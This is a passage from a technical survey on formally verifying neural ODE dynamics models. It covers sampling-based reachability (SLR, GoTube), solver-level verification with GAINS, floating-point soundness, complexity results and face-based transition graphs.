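SLR's convergence theorem avoids the problem by giving every sample the same small cap. Its radius is r = (μ − 1)d(x₁)/λ, where x₁ is the first sample and λ holds for the whole surface. If a later sample lies within r of x*, the ball is correct. The sufficient number of samples is

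N = ln γ / ln(1 − q), with q = Γ(n/2) / (2√π Γ((n+1)/2)) · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here γ is the permitted probability of error, n is the dimension and Γ is the gamma function. The number q is a lower bound on the fraction of the surface that the cap covers, and ρ = r√(1 − r²/(4δ₀²)) is the radius of the flat disc at the base of the cap. For small q, N is about −ln γ / q, so it grows slowly as the user asks for more confidence but exponentially with the dimension. The paper also gives the growth rate as −ln γ · (δ₀/r)²ⁿ, which is looser than the formula, where the exponent is only n − 1.

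The best case is a flow that stretches all directions equally, since then r = (μ − 1)δ₀. With μ = 1.1, the formula gives these numbers for one ball:

| Dimension | Samples for γ = 0.01 | Samples for γ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 499 |
| 3 | 1,845 | 6,456 |
| 5 | 247,000 | 864,000 |
| 12 | 4.0 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

Lowering μ from 1.1 to 1.05 roughly halves r, which multiplies the number by about 2,000 in 12 dimensions. Gruenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a large μ and reducing it only if the ball overlaps an unsafe region. For a graph, the corresponding rule would be to reduce μ only for cells whose extra edges make a proof fail.

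### What the stated probability means

The model is deterministic, and the only randomness is in SLR's choice of samples. Once SLR has chosen them, the ball either contains every solution from the starting ball or it doesn't. An error probability of 0.01 means that over many independent runs of SLR from the same starting ball, on average at most one in a hundred would produce a ball that some solution escapes.

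The figure is not the share of solutions that escape, which is zero if the ball is correct and could be tiny or substantial if it is wrong.

Bounding only the share of starting states that end beyond some distance would be much easier. If m is the largest final distance among 459 random starting states, then with 99 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of all starting states end farther away than m, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01. This holds in any dimension. But a sound graph needs an edge even if only one state in a million follows it, so the builder needs the harder guarantee, which covers every starting state.

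### What GoTube changed

In their GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues report that their own implementation of SLR was too slow even for the three-dimensional Dubins car. They attribute this to the interval bounds on the stretching factor, the computation needed for climbing, and the number of trajectories to integrate. GoTube therefore omits climbing, simulates large batches of samples in parallel on a graphics processor, and replaces the interval bound with a statistical estimate.

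For each sample x, GoTube computes the stretching factor λₓ at that state alone. It then estimates how quickly the factor varies across the surface, using the quotients |λₓ − λ_y| / ‖x − y‖ for random pairs of states. If Δ is an upper limit on these quotients, then d rises by at most λₓr + Δr² within distance r of x. Setting this equal to μm − d(x) gives the radius of a statistical cap:

r = (−λₓ + √(λₓ² + 4Δ(μm − d(x)))) / (2Δ).

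In the earlier example, Δ = 10 would shrink the cap from 0.075 to 0.058.

However, Δ is only a high quantile of the quotients in random samples, and a steeper region may lie between the sampled states. The published theorem reflects this limitation by defining the maximum m* over sets of a fixed number m of states instead of over the whole ball. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than the one SLR is meant to provide.

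Steep regions are easy to miss in high dimensions. On the surface of a 12-dimensional ball, a cap with about half the ball's radius covers 0.01 per cent of the area, so a thousand random samples have a 90 per cent chance of all missing it. If the flow stretches states unusually far only in that cap, neither m nor Δ reflects the stretching when the samples miss it, whereas SLR's interval bound would account for it.

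GoTube also computes its confidence from the sizes of the caps without using their positions, so the 12-dimensional linear example applies to it. In that example, the stretching factor is the same everywhere, which makes Δ zero. GoTube also has no climbing step to find the farthest states.

### GoTube's experiments

Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube on a workstation with one graphics processor and limited each run to one hour. The table compares GoTube's average volumes at μ = 1.1 with the best result among LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD, except in the robot-arm rows, where the comparison is with LRT-NG only.

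| Model | Dimension | Initial radius | Horizon | Confidence | GoTube | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.01 | 15 | 99% | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 99% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Robot arm | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.45 | 2.26 |
| Cart-pole with neural ODE | 12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 99% | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Cart-pole with neural ODE | 12 | 0.0001 | 10 | 95% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | all failed |
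| Cart-pole with LTC | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 99% | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ |
| Cart-pole with LTC | 12 | 0.0001 | 10 | 95% | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | all failed |

On the first cart-pole, GoTube's tube over one time unit is about three million times smaller in volume than LRT-NG's, or about 3.5 times narrower per coordinate. For Dubins car, a run with 20,000 samples produced a tube covering a 40-second horizon at 99 per cent confidence. Computing time grows only linearly with the horizon.

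GoTube had less of an advantage with small starting sets and short horizons. On the robot arm with an initial radius of 0.005, LRT-NG's average volume was about a third of GoTube's over the first 3.5 seconds, but GoTube did better from 10 to 40 seconds. In further tests on three systems with recurrent networks, including the 16-dimensional one that learned its dynamics from data, a smaller μ reduced the volume but increased the runtime.

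A smaller ball is clearly better only if it contains all the reachable states, because a ball can also be smaller by missing some. Comparing volumes favours GoTube because the other tools' enclosures are guaranteed to contain every reachable state, while GoTube's balls do so only with a stated probability. The GoTube paper doesn't report how often a long independent search finds a state outside its balls, which would be the most direct test of the stated confidence. The ranking also depends on the settings, since GoTube's sets were mostly the largest in the NNVODE comparison.

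### One instant or the whole tube

Both papers use "tube" to mean a list of balls at chosen instants. Gruenbacher and colleagues state that SLR's confidence of 1 − γ also holds for the whole list. Their theorems don't support this, because they concern a single instant, and SLR restarts its sampling at each one. For k instants, the union bound gives a confidence of only 1 − kγ. With ten balls at 99 per cent each, the guaranteed confidence for the list is 90 per cent.

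GoTube's theorem also covers only one instant at a time. In the instructions for the code, Gruenbacher and colleagues nevertheless say that γ = 0.1 gives a tube with 90 per cent confidence. One of their example commands builds a one-second tube for the cart-pole from 50 balls, one every 0.02 seconds, with γ = 0.05. The balls' error probabilities add up to 2.5, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the tube as a whole. For that bound to give 95 per cent confidence in all 50 balls, each needs γ = 0.001, which would raise SLR's sample bound by a factor of 2.3.

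The true joint confidence may be higher than the lower bound obtained from the union bound. GoTube follows the same samples from one instant to the next, so errors at neighbouring instants are likely to occur together. But neither paper proves a tighter bound.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube to train a controller that imitates an expert. It first builds a tube around the expert's trajectories. During training, the novice controller runs the system while the state is well inside the tube, and the expert takes over when the state gets too far from the centre.

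On a simulated inverted pendulum, control switched between novice and expert about 32 times before the novice had learned the task, compared with about 1,430 times for LazyDAgger, an earlier method. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the number of switches fell from 536 to 84, but the final reward was about 10 per cent lower. Computing the tubes took between ten minutes and three hours.

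Lemmel and colleagues used γ = 0.2 and an initial radius of 0.1. They report μ as 1.1 in the text but 1.0 in an appendix table. With μ = 1, the ball reaches only as far as the farthest sample, and GoTube's theorem does not apply because it requires μ > 1. In the appendix, they also propose a safety guarantee that treats the confidence as covering all instants together. With γ = 0.2 per instant, the union bound's lower limit on that joint confidence falls to zero at five instants.

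These gaps may be acceptable when deciding when an expert should step in. If the tube is slightly too small, the expert takes over more often than necessary. But in a transition graph, a ball that is too small can remove an edge.

### From balls to transitions

Someone building the abstraction could use these balls to find a cell's edges, again by combining published methods. But the stated probability of error doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

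The centre and the samples come from an ordinary numerical solver, whose error is unrelated to γ and doesn't shrink with more samples. If a validated solver proves that every computed sample is within ε of the true end state, the builder can add ε to each measured distance before computing m and the caps. The centre needs no correction, because the ball can be drawn around any fixed point. As with the doubled system, each validated run starts from a single state, so its intervals should stay narrow.

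The starting ball must also cover the whole cell. If the cell has equal sides, the ball is 1.4 times as wide as the cell in two dimensions and almost 3.5 times as wide in 12, where it spans several cells along each axis before the flow starts. Sampling the cell's own surface would avoid this, but the formula for q would have to change, because a cap near an edge or corner lies on several faces.

Finally, the balls hold only at the chosen instants. To check the times between those instants, the builder has to enlarge the balls using a proven bound on the speed, as CLRT does.

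### A hundred thousand balls

Suppose a grid has 10,000 cells and the builder computes balls at ten instants in each sampling period, making 100,000 balls in total. For 99 per cent confidence in the whole graph, each ball needs γ = 10⁻⁷ by the union bound. Since −ln 10⁻⁷ is 3.5 times −ln 0.01, SLR's sample bound for each ball is 3.5 times what it would be for one ball at 99 per cent confidence.

In two dimensions, this means 499 samples per ball in the best case. Each cell can use the same samples at all ten instants, because the union bound doesn't require independent errors. The whole grid then needs about five million trajectories, which is feasible. In five dimensions, a grid of 10,000 cells would need about 8.6 billion trajectories, even though it has only about six cells per axis.

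GoTube's statistical caps scale much worse as γ shrinks. To estimate Δ, its proof uses the largest quotient in each of many random batches, with an allowance for the difference between the observed distribution and the true one. After k batches, this allowance is at least √(ln(1/g)/(2k)), where g = 1 − √(1 − γ) is about half of γ. The quantile exists only if the allowance is no larger than g, so k must be at least ln(1/g)/(2g²). This is about 105,000 batches for γ = 0.01 and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for γ = 10⁻⁷. The factor of 3.5 therefore applies only to SLR.

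If all the enclosures are correct, the induction over sampling periods holds for unlimited time. The probability of error therefore does not grow with the length of the path or the number of properties a user checks on the finished graph. It does grow if the builder keeps recomputing the graph. For example, if the first graph contains a path to an unsafe cell and the builder draws new samples until the path disappears, the final graph may appear safe only because an edge is missing by chance.

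A builder who refines the grid therefore has to count every ball from every attempt. If the total number of balls is unknown in advance, the builder can give the k-th ball an error probability γ of 0.01/(k(k + 1)), since these values add up to at most 0.01. For the 100,000th ball, γ is about 10⁻¹², and SLR needs six times as many samples as it does for γ = 0.01.

### When sampling helps a safety proof

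The main argument for these methods is that they compute each ball from simulations that begin in the original starting set, not from the previous ball. Enclosure errors therefore do not build up over time, which is why GoTube could cover 10 or 40 seconds where the other tools failed.

For a graph, long horizons help mainly where solutions take a long time to leave their cells. GoTube's results with wide starting sets are more relevant.

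The argument against this is that a single missing edge can invalidate a proof, as one did in the Euler graph of the one-neuron model. A ball that misses some reachable states doesn't always leave out an edge, because those states may lie in a cell that the ball intersects anyway. But the builder can't tell which balls miss states.

SLR can make the random error extremely small with moderate extra computation, so this error need not be the main obstacle. The larger difficulty is that the sound version of its bound needs too many samples in high dimensions, and the faster version lacks a proof that the stated confidence is correct.

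Simulated trajectories can also save work before a guaranteed tool runs. If a solution from cell C ends in cell D, every sound graph needs the edge from C to D. A builder can collect these edges from fast simulations, using validated integration to confirm any end state close to a border, and search them for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one. If such a path exists, no sound graph with the same cells and sampling period can prove safety, so the builder should change the grid or the period before starting hours of guaranteed enclosure computations.

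## GAINS: verifying what the solver computes

The tools discussed so far aim to enclose the exact flow. Zeqiri and colleagues built the verifier GAINS (Graph based Abstract Interpretation for Neural ODEs) to enclose the solver's output instead. They treat that output as the deployed model because a program acts on the numbers its solver returns.

Fixed-step solvers are easier to verify than adaptive ones. They need no new method, because existing verifiers can analyse the stacked residual blocks without adding a margin for the Euler error. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) similarly designs deep networks as discretized neural ODEs.

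### How the step size depends on the state

An adaptive solver computes each step with two methods and divides the difference between their results by a tolerance that the user sets. If this ratio, δ, is above 1, the solver discards the step and tries again with a smaller one. Whether or not it accepts the step, the solver usually multiplies the step size h by δ^(−1/p), where p is the solver's order.

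An example is the one-neuron model dx/dt = −tanh x with the cell [1, 1.25], a first step of 1/2 and a tolerance of 0.05. The two methods are Euler's and Heun's, which has order 2 and averages the slopes at the two ends of the Euler step. From the state 1, δ is 1.06, so the solver rejects the step and tries again with h = 0.487. From 1.25, δ is 0.85, so it accepts the step and continues with h = 0.542. The states between 1 and 1.25 give every step size between 0.487 and 0.542.

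The number of steps can also differ between states. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) describes the solver's computation as a network whose depth depends on its input. A verifier for ordinary networks requires one fixed sequence of layers, but the states in a single cell produce infinitely many sequences.

### Restricting the step sizes

GAINS replaces the rule with one that allows only three changes. For a whole-number factor α, the solver:

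- divides h by α and repeats the step if δ is above 1;
- accepts the step and keeps h if δ is at most 1 but above α^(−p);
- accepts the step and multiplies h by α if δ is at most α^(−p).

The lower threshold accounts for how the error grows with step size. With a method of order p, making the step α times as long should multiply δ by about α^p, so the solver lengthens the step only if the longer one should stay within the tolerance. Every step size is now the first one times a power of α, except that the solver shortens the last step if it would overshoot the end time.

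Zeqiri and colleagues call this a controlled adaptive solver and use α = 2 in all their experiments. A standard solver may choose the first step size from the initial state, which would again allow a continuous range of step sizes. At test time, GAINS fixes the first step size to a running average from training.

The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. On trained image classifiers, the controlled solver tended to take more steps than a standard one with the same tolerance, but its errors were much smaller for the same number of steps. The controlled solver has a minimum step size of 0.02. If that is still too large to meet the tolerance, the solver stops adjusting the step size and finishes with fixed steps. Zeqiri and colleagues report that this happened only early in training.

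### The graph of times and step sizes

There are now finitely many step sequences, but their number can grow exponentially with the integration time. GAINS avoids following each one separately by building a trajectory graph. Each node is a pair (t, h) of a time and a step size, with a box containing every state the solver can hold when it reaches that pair. To build the graph, GAINS repeats these steps:

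1. Pick the unprocessed node with the earliest time and, among those, the largest step size.
2. Compute one solver step for the whole box, including an interval for δ.
3. Add a node for each change of h that this interval allows.
4. If the graph already has that node, enlarge its box to cover the old and new states.

The process ends when every path has reached the final time. In the paper's small example, the first step size is 1/2, the factor is 2 and the final time is 1. At (0, 1/2), the interval for δ rules out a longer step, so the solver either accepts the step and moves to (1/2, 1/2) or rejects it and moves to (0, 1/4). From (0, 1/4), it always accepts the step and either keeps h, moving to (1/4, 1/4), or doubles it, moving to (1/4, 1/2).

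The one-neuron model begins with the same split. With the Euler–Heun pair and exact ranges at each step, the whole graph has eight nodes:

| Node (t, h) | Box | Range of δ | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | [1, 1.25] | 0.85 to 1.06 | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | [1, 1.25] | 0.18 to 0.23 | (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | [0.821, 1.047] | 1.02 to 1.13 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | [0.821, 1.047] | 0.22 to 0.26 | (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) |
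| (1/2, 1/2) | [0.665, 0.868] | 1.12 to 1.14 | (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | [0.665, 0.868] | 0.251 to 0.262 | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | [0.533, 0.706] | 0.246 to 0.262 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | [0.423, 0.567] | | |

Two paths lead to (1/2, 1/2). One half-length step gives the box [0.672, 0.868], and two quarter-length steps give [0.665, 0.863]. GAINS merges these boxes into [0.665, 0.868] and continues from there only once. The merged box contains every state that either path reaches, and it may also contain states that neither reaches.

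Zeqiri and colleagues' upper bound on the number of nodes is about 280 when the final time is 1, the minimum step is 0.02 and α = 2. For a final time T, they bound the number of solver steps by a multiple of T² log² T. With boxes alone, the number of steps grows more slowly, because no node has more than three outgoing edges.

The example also shows that the solver's map can jump. A starting state just below 1.077 fails the first test and ends at about 0.464, while one just above it passes and ends at about 0.468. The flow has no such jumps. Methods that propagate only a cell's boundary rely on the flow being continuous and one-to-one, so they cannot be used for an adaptive solver's output.

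### Linear bounds along the edges

Boxes lose the relations between coordinates, so GAINS can also bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. Substituting these bounds backwards through the solver steps gives bounds on the final state in terms of the starting state. This technique comes from DeepPoly, a verifier for ordinary networks.

Where a node has several outgoing edges, the substitution produces several upper bounds, one for each path the solver may take. A valid bound has to be at least as large as their maximum, which is usually not linear. GAINS rewrites the maximum of two bounds u₁ and u₂ as

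max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁),

and then applies the linear upper bound that DeepPoly already uses for a ReLU neuron. For example, let u₁ = s and u₂ = −s, with s between −1 and 1. The ReLU term is ReLU(−2s), which is at most 1 − s on this range, so the combined bound is s + 1 − s = 1. No linear function that stays above both has a smaller average over the range.

A linear program could find the best bound directly, but it would need one constraint for each of the 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional box. Zeqiri and colleagues compared their method with a linear program that samples the corners. The linear program was more precise up to about 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long. Verifying one input involves solving several hundred of these bounding problems, in up to 512 dimensions.

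### Results on images and hospital records

Zeqiri and colleagues tested GAINS on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each classifier has two convolutional layers and one neural ODE layer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that GAINS proves the classifier labels correctly for any change of up to ε in each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They also trained networks for verification by penalizing wide bounds on perturbed inputs. The table shows the results for the first 1,000 test images.

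| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.8% | 0% |
| MNIST | GAINS, ε up to 0.11 | 95.5% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | GAINS, ε up to 0.22 | 91.8% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 88.6% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAINS, ε up to 0.11 | 75.1% | 13.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAINS, ε up to 0.22 | 71.5% | 55.0% |

Networks trained with ε up to 0.11 reach a certified accuracy of 89.0 per cent on MNIST and 62.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. MNIST networks trained with ε up to 0.22 reach 79.7 per cent at ε = 0.2. An ε of 0.1 is about 13 times the largest pixel change in NNVODE's MNIST tests, but the networks in those tests were not trained for verification.

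PHYSIO-NET is closer to a dynamics problem. It contains 8,000 hospital records with 35 features measured over up to 48 hours, and the model predicts a patient's last measurements without seeing the 6, 12 or 24 hours before them. Most features have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. A prediction counts as certified if changing the inputs by up to ε cannot raise its error above 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01.

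After training with ε up to 0.2, GAINS certified 93.1, 80.3 and 89.4 per cent of predictions for the three gaps at ε = 0.1, and 70.5, 38.5 and 50.5 per cent at ε = 0.2. This training raised the average error on unchanged inputs from 0.474 to 0.576 for the 6-hour gap, and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the longer gaps.

GAINS certified nothing for models with standard training on any of the three datasets, at any ε tested. Someone who wants to verify an existing dynamics model may therefore have to retrain it or use much smaller cells.

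Zeqiri and colleagues also perturbed images specifically to change the solver's sequence of steps. With ε = 0.1, they succeeded on 98.9 per cent of MNIST images after standard training and on 65 to 73 per cent after GAINS training. For most images, a verifier that followed only the steps for the unchanged image would therefore miss other sequences the solver could take.

### From GAINS calls to transitions

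As with TNODEV, one can build a transition graph by calling GAINS once per cell, though no published work seems to have done this. In the one-neuron example, the box [0.423, 0.567] overlaps the cells [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75], so the cell [1, 1.25] gets the same two edges as with the exact flow.

The induction over sampling periods needs more care than before, because an adaptive solver carries its step size from one step to the next. In the example, some states end the first period with a step size of 1/4 and others with 1/2, but a new call always starts with 1/2. The simple graph is correct only if the deployed program restarts the solver at every sampling time.

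If the program instead makes one long call, each node of the transition graph must record the step size as well as the cell. With a first step of 1/2 and a minimum of 0.02, there are six possible step sizes up to 1, so the graph can have six times as many nodes. The solver must also be set to stop at each sampling time, because otherwise a step can run past it.

The program must use the controlled solver too, because a proof for that solver does not apply to a program that uses the usual step-size rule, even with the same network and tolerance.

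Under these conditions, a search that reaches no unsafe cell proves that the predictions are safe at every sampling time, but it does not prove the same for the flow. Suppose the set [0.419, 0.422] is unsafe. The flow takes the state 1 to 0.4199, which is in this set, while the solver returns 0.4231, and the GAINS box misses the set. To extend the result to the flow, the builder would have to enlarge the box by a proven bound on the solver's error, as with the Euler margin.

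GAINS also does not bound the states between solver steps. The boxes at its intermediate nodes cover every state that the solver accepts, so the builder can check those boxes against the unsafe set without further computation. But starting from the state 1, the solver goes from 0.821 to 0.665 in one step, while the flow passes through every value in between.

### Models that fit only their own solver

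The best argument for verifying the solver is that the model is trained through it. Suppose the real process follows dx/dt = −x, the data are one time unit apart, and the model is trained with a single Euler step of length 1. A perfect fit requires x + f(x) = e^(−1)x, so the network learns f(x) = −0.632x. From the state 1, the solver then predicts the correct value, 0.368. The exact flow of the learned field reaches 0.531, so a proof about that flow would not apply to the data or to the program's predictions.

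Zhu, Jin and colleagues analyse this effect in general in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). They define a modified vector field for which the solver's output matches the exact solution of the true equation, and prove that training approximates this field instead of the true one. For smooth (analytic) fields and short enough time intervals, the learned field differs from the true one by at most a multiple of hᵖ plus a term for the remaining training error. In their pendulum experiment, the difference scaled as h to the power 1.01 with Euler's method and 1.97 with the midpoint rule, which has order 2.

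Ott and colleagues found the same dependence on the solver in classifiers, in a study that later appeared as *ResNet After All?*. The solver also affects training. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026) points out that the gradients used to adjust the weights contain the solver's error.

The reply is that a dynamics model represents a continuous process. An aircraft doesn't move in solver steps, so the flow is the right thing to verify, and a model that works with only one step size is faulty. *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga et al., 2022) proposes a test for this fault. The test runs the trained model with smaller and smaller steps and measures its error on data from the true system. The model passes if the error levels off near the value it had with the training step.

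Their first example is an oscillator whose state circles the origin, with data 0.1 time units apart. A linear network can represent the true field exactly, but the one trained with Euler steps had a low error only at h = 0.1 and failed the test. This is because the linear field that makes Euler steps of 0.1 fit the data perfectly has a slight inward pull, which cancels the outward drift of Euler's method. The field's exact trajectories spiral inwards, losing about 27 per cent of their distance from the origin on each turn.

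A network trained with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method passed. The results were the same on four other systems, including a pendulum and a fluid flow. Krishnapriyan and colleagues exclude chaotic and extremely stiff systems and note that passing does not prove the model has learned the true dynamics.

This test is worth running before choosing what to verify. If the model fails, retraining it with shorter solver steps or a higher-order method is better than verifying its flow. Ott and colleagues automate part of this process by comparing the training solver with a more accurate one every 50 training steps and reducing the step size if accuracy drops. If retraining is impossible, a proof about the solver is still meaningful for the step size used in training.

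The choice between verifying the solver and verifying the flow matters less if the model passes. In the one-neuron example, the two differ by less than 0.01 at time 1 and give the same edges on a grid with cells 0.25 wide. Anyone making a claim about the physical process should then verify the flow, because the claim has to cover every instant. But if the goal is to know when a program will raise an alarm based on its predictions, they should verify the solver, since the alarm depends on the computed numbers.

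### Rounding in the deployed program

If the deployed program is the model, its rounding is part of the model too. Outward rounding ensures that an enclosure contains the exact mathematical result, but the program may return a different number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can correctly bound the exact result and still fail to bound the program's output.

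The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding the 1 gives 1. Hardware and software libraries determine the order, which can change with the number of inputs processed together.

Szász and colleagues built neurons that detect such differences and added them to an MNIST classifier, so that certain orders or precisions trigger wrong predictions. On the same graphics processor, one network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed one. They ran several verifiers on these networks, including DeepPoly, the source of GAINS's linear bounds. All of them missed the hardest order-dependent trigger and the precision-dependent one. GAINS itself was not tested.

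These networks were deliberately built to fail. In an ordinary model, changing the order usually alters only the last few digits, but an adaptive solver can magnify such a change. In the one-neuron example, a rounding error in δ near the starting state 1.077 determines whether the solver accepts the first step, and therefore whether it predicts 0.464 or 0.468.

Interval bounds hold for the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and these never vary. If the order is unknown, a standard result from numerical analysis still limits the error of adding n numbers to at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation. For the sabotaged sum, this gives a margin of about 4, which covers both results. For 100 numbers in single precision whose absolute values add up to 10, the margin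 is only about 0.00006. Widening the bounds on every sum by this margin, including the sums that determine δ, would make GAINS keep both branches whenever rounding could change the solver's decision.

### The hardness of discretized reachability

Verifying the solver does not make the problem easy in the worst case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study whether a discretized neural ODE with five state variables can get from a convex starting region to a convex target region. Their answer depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

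- If the input is at least as long as the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known.
- If the limit is written in binary, so that a short input can allow exponentially many steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, and an efficient general algorithm is impossible.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer.

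The proof builds networks that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and stores the machine's tape in the digits of the state variables. It assumes exact arithmetic and a vector field that changes from one time unit to the next. The solver is a splitting method with steps of length 1, which handles each layer's linear part and activation in turn. The layers must have invertible weight matrices and use leaky ReLU, a ReLU variant with a small slope for negative inputs. Bournez and colleagues do not check invertibility for the network in their five-dimensional theorem.

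A more direct argument avoids both the invertibility condition and the dependence on time. Bournez and colleagues prove the same three results for repeatedly applying one ReLU network N to a state with four variables. If the vector field is f(x) = N(x) − x, an Euler step of length 1 computes x + f(x) = N(x). Reachability for Euler's method with this step size is therefore just as hard, even in four dimensions.

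These results do not apply to the exact flow, and Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the flow of a Lipschitz piecewise-linear field can simulate a Turing machine. The results also do not show that trained models are hard to verify. The simulation multiplies small differences by 4 whenever the tape moves, and Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier for networks that never increase distances between points.

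The undecidability result also depends on exact arithmetic. A double-precision number can store only about 26 of the digits the construction uses, so a deployed program could not simulate an unlimited tape. A deterministic program of this kind has finitely many states, so its reachability is decidable in principle, although there are too many states to list. Because reachability is undecidable for the exact discretized model, no procedure for refining the grid can settle every case.

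## Neural Abstractions and transitions without a sampling period

Every graph so far depends on a sampling period, and finding its edges requires bounding where solutions are when the period ends. Drawing edges only between neighbouring cells can avoid this. A solution is a continuous curve, so it must cross a boundary to reach another cell, and it can cross a face only where the vector field f points through it.

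### The sign of one component on a face

Suppose two cells share a face on which the coordinate xᵢ is constant. Solutions cross the face towards the upper cell where fᵢ is positive and towards the lower cell where fᵢ is negative. The graph therefore has an edge from the lower cell to the upper one if fᵢ is positive anywhere on the face, and an edge in the other direction if fᵢ is negative anywhere on it. A cell with a face on the border of the domain has an edge to the outside node if f points outwards anywhere on that face.

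*Dynamically-Driven Timed Automaton Abstractions for Proving Liveness of Continuous Systems* (Carter and Navarro-López, 2012) describes this rule as part of a method by Maler and Batt. Its application to a trained neural ODE is this report's own. For each face, the builder needs upper and lower bounds on one network output over an (n − 1)-dimensional box. Interval arithmetic or a verifier for ordinary networks can provide these bounds for both ReLU and tanh networks. As before, the builder keeps the edge if a bound is inconclusive.

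Multi-affine vector fields need even less computation. Kloetzer and Belta, in *Reachability analysis of multi-affine systems*, evaluate the field only at the vertices of the cells, apart from some root finding. These fields are linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so every component takes its extreme values on a face at that face's vertices. Networks lack this property. For example, if fᵢ is |y| − 0.5 on a face where y runs from −1 to 1, it equals 0.5 at both ends and −0.5 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss a transition.

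In the one-neuron model, dx/dt = −tanh x, each face is a single state. The field is −0.7616 at x = 1 and −0.8483 at x = 1.25, so the cell [1, 1.25] leads only to [0.75, 1]. The search continues downwards one cell at a time and stops at [0, 0.25], because the field is 0 at x = 0. This proves that no solution from [1, 1.25] ever rises above 1.25 or falls below 0. The graph with τ = 1 gave a weaker lower limit of −0.25, which held only at sampling times. The search also visits [0.75, 1], so it detects the unsafe set [0.8, 0.9] without a separate check between samples.

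The rule produces few edges, but the number of cells in the grid stays the same. In the two-neuron example, the cell [1, 1.25] × [0, 0.25] has one edge to the left and one upwards, compared with six for the boxes at τ = 1. A cell in 12 dimensions can have at most 24 edges to other cells, while a box that crosses one grid line per axis gives 4,096.

All this applies only to the exact flow. A solver's output can jump over a whole cell without ever landing on a face.

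### Solutions through corners and along faces

Suppose the search doesn't reach the outside node, and let U be the union of all cells it visits. f never points from a visited cell into an unvisited neighbor, because otherwise the search would have followed an edge there. Nagumo's theorem then shows that no solution leaves U. The theorem requires a Lipschitz vector field that points into U or along its boundary at every boundary state.

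The condition needs checking at corners, where several cells meet. In two dimensions, let p be the upper right corner of a visited cell, and suppose both components of f(p) are positive. Then f(p) points into the diagonally opposite cell, which shares no face with the first. But p lies on all four faces that meet there, so f₁ is positive somewhere on the face between the first cell and its right-hand neighbour, and f₂ is positive somewhere on the face between that neighbour and the diagonal cell. The graph therefore has both edges, and the search has visited the diagonal cell. In higher dimensions, the same argument changes one coordinate at a time.

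A solution can also slide along a face if fᵢ is 0 there. It then stays in both closed cells, so no edge is needed.

The Lipschitz condition matters for faces where the speed is 0. Under dx/dt = √|x|, the rule gives no edge from [−1, 0] to [0, 1], because the field is 0 on their common boundary. But one solution starting at −1 reaches 0 after two time units and then keeps increasing. Tanh and ReLU networks are Lipschitz, so their solutions cannot cross a boundary where the field is 0.

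### How long a solution can stay in a cell

An edge between two cells means that a solution may cross from one to the other, but does not guarantee that it will. The field f(x) = −(x − 1.125)² is negative at both ends of [1, 1.25], so this cell has the same outgoing edge as it does under −tanh x. But the field is 0 at 1.125, so a solution that starts between 1.125 and 1.25 never leaves the cell. Carter and Navarro-López conclude that a purely discrete graph cannot prove that a system eventually reaches a given set of states, because the graph does not guarantee that time progresses.

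Maler and Batt's method adds clocks to the graph, which turns it into a timed automaton. If dᵢ is the width of a cell in coordinate i, a solution can stay in the cell for at most

minᵢ dᵢ / min|fᵢ|,

where the inner minimum is over the whole cell. In [1, 1.25], the speed is at least 0.7616, so every solution leaves within 0.33 time units. The exact limit is 0.31. The bounds for the next three cells are 0.40, 0.55 and 1.03, and adding up the unrounded values proves that every solution from [1, 1.25] is in [0, 0.25] after at most 2.29 time units. The true figure is 1.85. The last cell has no finite bound, which is correct because the solution at 0 never moves.

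A maximum speed gives the opposite bound. No solution can cross [0.75, 1] from top to bottom in less than 0.25/0.7616 ≈ 0.328 time units. Adding the corresponding times for the next two cells shows that no solution from the starting cell enters [0, 0.25] before time 1.26. The builder can use these bounds to check deadlines, but must bound f over whole cells as well as over faces.

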